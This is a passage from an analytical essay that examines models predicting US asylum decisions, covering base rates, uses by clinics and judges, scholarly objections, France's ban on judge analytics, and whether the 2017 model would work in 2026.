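The pattern partly follows from judges' grant rates. If a judge grants 5% of cases, always guessing denial is right 95% of the time, however carefully the judge considers each case. For a judge who grants half, the same guess is right only 50% of the time. Dunn and colleagues concede that "some of this may be mechanical", since a judge who always or never grants asylum is bound to be predictable. They add that accuracy also varies among judges with similar grant rates, which grant rates can't explain. But they don't report whether the more predictable judges in such a group hold fewer sessions, a comparison they would need to support their suspicion.

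Chen later added that judges with middling grant rates hold more sessions than those who rarely grant asylum, and that judges with higher grant rates hold more sessions on average. Chen suggests that the generous judges may be collecting information to justify their decisions. This pattern weakens any general link between predictability and haste, because a judge who grants 95% of cases is as easy to predict as one who grants 5%.

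A simpler explanation is that grants may take more sessions than denials. Suppose every judge needs three sessions for a grant and two for a denial. A judge who grants 5% of cases would average 2.05 sessions, one who grants half would average 2.5, and one who grants 95% would average 2.95. These averages reproduce both of Chen's findings, even though all three judges give the same attention to the same kind of case. The same difference would also produce the 2017 result if most of the highly predictable judges rarely grant asylum. Neither Chen nor Dunn and colleagues report session counts separately for grants and denials, so this explanation remains untested.

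Differences in caseload could have a similar effect. Raman and colleagues found that applicants without a lawyer won asylum in 2.7% of proceedings, compared with 26.3% for those with one. Applicants without a lawyer were also much more likely to be detained, and their proceedings were shorter. A judge who hears many such cases may be predictable and hold few sessions because of the docket.

Judges with the same grant rate can differ in predictability because they hear different cases. Suppose half the applicants in one court come from a country with a 90% grant rate and half from a country with a 10% rate, while all the applicants in another court come from a country with a 50% rate. Judges in both courts grant half their cases, but a model that predicts from nationality alone will be right 90% of the time in the first court and 50% in the second. Dunn and colleagues argue that differences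 between applicants are unlikely to explain differences in predictability because cases are randomly assigned, but this argument holds only for judges in the same court at the same time.

Dunn, Sagun, Şirin and Chen also consider whether the database leaves out evidence that would explain the decisions. They reply that judges who hold more sessions are less predictable, so the number of sessions must contain some information. It probably does, but that information could be about the type of case or the outcome as easily as about the judge's attention. A count of sessions doesn't show how long each one lasted or what happened in it.

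### What can a prediction reveal about a hearing?

A prediction made before the hearing can show how closely outcomes follow facts already on record. If two judges in the same court receive similar cases, and one judge's decisions follow nationality much more closely than the other's, that is a good reason to examine how that judge conducts hearings.

The judge's predictive power can't show that the judge ignored the evidence. Suppose 80% of applicants from a country at war can prove that they qualify for asylum. A judge who examines every claim carefully and decides correctly will grant 80% of them, so someone who guesses "granted" every time, without hearing any testimony, will be right 80% of the time.

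Unpredictable judges may not be listening any more carefully than predictable ones. A judge who reacts to an applicant's face or manner in the first minute may be very hard to predict from court records, because the records contain neither. The 1993 psychology study that Dunn and colleagues cite on snap judgments examined impressions of this kind, which people formed from half a minute of a teacher's nonverbal behaviour.

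## Who could use early predictions, and what are the objections?

Dunn and colleagues proposed several uses for early predictions. An applicant could learn how much the decision depends on things other than their own story, such as the judge. A legal clinic could estimate an applicant's chances before spending any time on the case. A judge could enter the basic facts of a case and see the model's prediction, given the judge's past decisions. Dunn and colleagues also suggested building a simpler model to estimate how much an applicant would gain by moving to another court's area.

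A forecast helps an applicant most if they can act on it, and Dunn and colleagues name only two possible actions, finding a lawyer and moving. New York's grant rate was 28 points higher than Florida's, but a Haitian applicant in Miami can't expect to gain that much by moving there. New York's rate is high partly because its courts hear most of the Chinese cases, and the applicant might still be assigned a strict judge.

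A forecast could also do harm. An applicant who hears that people like them win 9% of the time may give up a strong claim, even though the forecast uses no information about the claim itself.

### Which client should a clinic take?

Suppose a legal clinic has time for one more client. The model gives Amina a 15% chance of asylum and Luis a 70% chance. The clinic will take Luis if it wants a high success rate, or Amina if it thinks Luis will probably win without its help.

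The clinic needs to know how much its help would raise each person's chance, which the forecasts don't measure. If a lawyer would raise Amina's chance from 15% to 40% and Luis's from 70% to 80%, the clinic does more good by taking Amina. But if Amina's judge denies almost everyone, a lawyer might raise her chance from the same 15% to only 18%, and then Luis is the better choice.

The 2017 model can't supply the missing figures. It uses whether an applicant had a lawyer, but applicants with lawyers may have had stronger claims to begin with. This yes-or-no input also leaves out how good the lawyer was. *Leveling the Odds*, a study of US asylum cases, found that applicants did better with no lawyer than with a poor one, while very capable lawyers could even the odds against the government.

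### Predicting appeals

In July 2018 Chen presented a similar model for appeals, which could help applicants who had lost decide whether to continue:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 67.5% | 0.625 |
| Nationality | 68.3% | 0.665 |
| Nationality and judge | 70.4% | 0.701 |
| Nationality, judge and year | 74.1% | 0.765 |
| Full model | 79.2% | 0.840 |

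Nationality alone predicts decisions slightly better than the identity of the original judge alone, and adding the judge to nationality improves accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. These figures don't support Chen's conclusion that the accuracy came largely from the judge's identity.

The share of appeals that failed is also unclear. In Chen's table of correct and incorrect predictions, it is 59.5%, but elsewhere Chen gives a success rate of 32.4%, which would mean that 67.6% failed. If 67.6% is right, the judge-only model is no more accurate than always guessing that the appeal will fail. The full model is more accurate than that guess by about 12 percentage points if 67.6% failed, or about 20 if 59.5% failed.

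Many applicants already seemed to know when to appeal. Of those the model predicted would win an appeal, 84.3% did appeal. Of those who did not appeal, the model predicted that only 6.4% would have won. Nobody can check the 6.4% figure, since those appeals never happened, but it suggests that the tool would change fairly few people's decisions.

By then Chen had put a test version of a prediction app online and was planning a randomised trial. Some court administrators, lawyers or judges would get the app, and court records would show whether it affected grant rates, appeals or disparities. Chen does not appear to have published results from the trial, and it may never have taken place.

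Experiments in these courts are possible. In *Legal Representation in Immigration Courts*, Benson, Coviello and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned law students to observe immigration judges. When an observer was present, judges were more likely to adjourn the first hearing so that the immigrant could look for a lawyer.

### Predictions without legal reasons

Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions and found only 12 that used suitable data. Most of the others took the facts of each case from the final judgment. Nobody has that text before the court decides, and judges may select the facts to fit their conclusion. The choice of text makes a large difference. In an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights, Medvedeva and others found that a model scored 0.92 on facts from final judgments but only 0.64 on facts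 that the court had published beforehand. (The score is F1, a measure of how well a model classifies cases, on which 1 is perfect.)

Medvedeva and McBride count Chen and Eagel's study among the 12, which had accuracies between 56% and 79%. They don't cite Dunn and colleagues. That model also avoids the main fault, because it uses court records rather than the text of judgments. It could still have narrower leaks, such as the name of a judge who took over the case later.

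Medvedeva and McBride also ask for explanations grounded in law. They consider these essential for people without a lawyer and desirable for lawyers, who can supply their own. The 2017 model does not provide legal explanations. It could show a Guatemalan applicant that their judge rarely grants claims like theirs, but not whether their evidence meets the legal definition of persecution.

One reply is that the real reason for a result may not be a legal one. If a judge denies nearly everyone, an applicant would surely want to know. But a lawyer is better placed than the applicant to understand that a forecast of 9% is not a judgment on the merits of the claim. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2023), in *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications*, similarly accept predictions as suggestions that lawyers can ignore, but oppose their use as recommendations to whoever decides the case.

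Medvedeva and McBride also worry that lawyers will base their strategy on things other than the merits. Lawyers have probably been doing this for a long time. Dunn and colleagues tested the judge's importance because practising lawyers had already told them about it.

### Should judges see the predictions?

In *The Human in the Feedback Loop*, Kinchin (2024) discusses the 2017 study and argues that refugee decisions don't work by extending patterns from past cases. Applicants can rarely prove what happened to them. The decision-maker has to compare possible explanations, for example that the applicant fled persecution or that they came for work and are lying, and choose the best one in light of all the evidence and any remaining doubts. The decision also concerns the future, since an applicant may have good reason to fear persecution even if nobody has harmed them yet.

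This is a strong argument against letting a model decide asylum claims, but a weaker one against forecasting what judges will do, because a forecast can be right without reproducing the judge's reasoning. Kinchin accepts that the existing models predict well overall and does not object to using them to reveal judges' habits or possible bias.

Kinchin worries that predictions will come to guide decisions. Nationality and family size would then start to replace the legal definition of a refugee, and predictions could reinforce past errors. Suppose judges grant 40% of claims from some country. A model that uses only nationality will predict "denied" for every claim. If judges follow the model, the grant rate falls to zero, and a new model trained on those decisions will appear perfect.

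Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, argue that judges should not use such predictions in individual cases. They were responding in part to an article Chen co-wrote, which claimed that an AI system could forecast what someone would decide "absent lapses in rationality".

If a model's predictions of "denied" have been right 80% of the time, that 80% is an average over many cases, not the chance that a typical judge would deny the case at hand. The judge knows much more about that case. Bex and Prakken compare this to an urn with 80% red balls and 20% blue ones. Someone who knows only those percentages should expect the top ball to be red, but someone who also knows that the blue balls went in last and the urn wasn't shaken should expect blue. A judge who has heard the testimony has this kind of extra knowledge, and would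 be wrong to rely on the average instead.

Doctors might defer to a program that detects skin cancer better than they do, but Bex and Prakken argue that this doesn't justify judges deferring to a model that predicts decisions. The doctor and the program are doing the same task, and examining the cells can show which of them was right. The model's task is different from the judge's, because a prediction counts as a success if it matches the judge's decision, even when that decision is wrong.

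These arguments apply to Dunn and colleagues' proposal if a judge consults the tool before deciding, but they have less force if the judge uses it to review closed cases. A judge who grants 5% of claims from a country, while colleagues with similar cases grant 40%, has a good reason to reconsider their own approach to those claims. However, a table of grant rates would show that gap without a random forest.

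It's also uncertain whether judges would pay much attention to predictions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss a court date. So far, these tools have had at most modest effects on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing, and judges often override them. Immigration judges might react differently to a prediction of their own behaviour, and Chen's trial could have shown whether they do.

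Chen himself raised a related objection in 2018. He wrote that to predict real decisions well, a model has to include influences that should play no part in them, so accuracy "is not always a good thing". He argued that any machine meant to replace judges would have to leave those influences out. This also undermines the claim about "lapses in rationality", because a model trained on past decisions will learn the lapses too unless somebody finds and removes them.

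### The French ban on profiling judges

In France, the judge-based part of the 2017 study would probably be a crime. Article 33 of the 2019 justice reform forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of magistrates and court clerks "with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting" their professional practices, as translated in Digitopoly's *The unintended consequences of France’s ban on statistical analysis of Judges* (2019). The amendment tabled in the lower house of parliament took its penalties from existing articles of the criminal code. The maximum is five years in prison, according to Artificial Lawyer's *France Bans Judge Analytics, 5 Years In Prison For Rule Breakers* (2019).

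The law still allows courts to publish judges' names. A legal technology expert quoted in Scottish Legal News' *France* (2019) called this a compromise with those who wanted to remove the names from online decisions.

The ban followed a dispute over SupraLegem, a website that Michaël Benesty and Anthony Sypniewski built in 2016. Benesty, a machine-learning specialist and qualified lawyer, gave his account in *The Judge Statistical Data Ban* (2019). According to Kinchin, the project applied machine learning to decisions on expelling migrants and found that some judges seemed much more willing than others to reject appeals, although the courts assigned cases randomly. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, a later account by one of the creators, instead describes SupraLegem as a search tool for tax work that was never meant to score judges. Both descriptions may be true, since a tool that labels who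 won each case can be used to compare judges whatever its purpose.

The judges' unions disagreed about what to do. At Ministry of Justice hearings, a union of administrative judges complained that SupraLegem had ranked judges by their decisions in immigration cases. Other unions warned of pressure on judges and of litigants shopping for a favourable court. But the Syndicat de la magistrature opposed removing judges' names, arguing that magistrates should not hide.

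France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban. According to McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges’ Decisions*, the Council considered the argument that better information would make litigants more equal, but found that the ban did not violate the right to a fair procedure. It noted that analyzing individual judges' decisions could help people choose their courts and judges, which would change how the justice system works. Dunn and colleagues suggested using a model in this way, to show applicants where to move.

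Critics object that the state has made it a crime to show how its own judges differ. Artificial Lawyer also points out that the law's reach is unclear. A firm that privately analysed one judge's record for a client might be breaking it, and the threat of prison would deter most people from testing this. Based on the American evidence, I think the more serious harm would be to public scrutiny, because TRAC's comparisons of named judges could not legally be made in the same form under such a law.

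In the United States, anyone can look up an immigration judge's record. TRAC publishes reports on named judges, and the makers of Asylum Tracker, a free phone app, advertise approval rates for more than 800 of them. Keeping the 2017 model away from applicants would therefore do little to stop them from seeking out lenient courts.

A French version of the model could still use everything except the judge. If the American results held in France, leaving the judge out would lower its accuracy by about 6 points. According to the SupraLegem account, however, judges' names added nothing to that project's model.

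### Would the model work in 2026?

The courts have changed so much that the 2017 model would need retraining, at the very least. Denial rates were already moving quickly when the study came out. They rose from 44.5% to 61.8% in the five years to fiscal year 2017, according to TRAC's *Asylum Representation Rates Have Fallen Amid Rising Denial Rates*. By June 2026 judges were denying 94.5% of claims. Here is what those rates do to the accuracy of always making the same guess:

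| Period | Denial rate | Best single guess | Base rate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2012 | 44.5% | Granted | 55.5% |
| Fiscal year 2017 | 61.8% | Denied | 61.8% |
| Data in the 2017 study | 65% | Denied | 65% |
| June 2026 | 94.5% | Denied | 94.5% |

An accuracy of 80% would be impressive in the first row but useless in the last. The imaginary model that was right in 16 of 20 cases identified five of the seven grants and 11 of the 13 denials. If it were equally good at recognising each outcome in 1,000 cases from June 2026, of which judges granted 55 and denied 945, it would identify about 39 of the grants and 800 of the denials. Its accuracy would rise to 84%, but always guessing "denied" would be right 94.5% of the time. The model would also predict a grant in about 145 cases that ended in denial, so only about one in five of its predicted grants would be correct.

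Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the model identifies grants and denials as well as before, which is unlikely with so many judges gone since 2024. The model has no data on how new judges decide, and the old records of those who stayed may be misleading. Kapoor and colleagues call this problem distribution shift, where a model trained on one population can fail on another. In an example from Chen's work on appeals, many Haitian applicants lost before 2009 but won after 2010, the year of the earthquake. A model trained on the earlier cases could not have predicted that change.

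Retraining on recent decisions would help, though grants are now scarce and new judges have short records. The retrained model should also be judged by its probability estimates rather than its accuracy. A clinic could use a model that reliably distinguished a 2% chance of asylum from a 20% chance, even though it would predict denial for both applicants.
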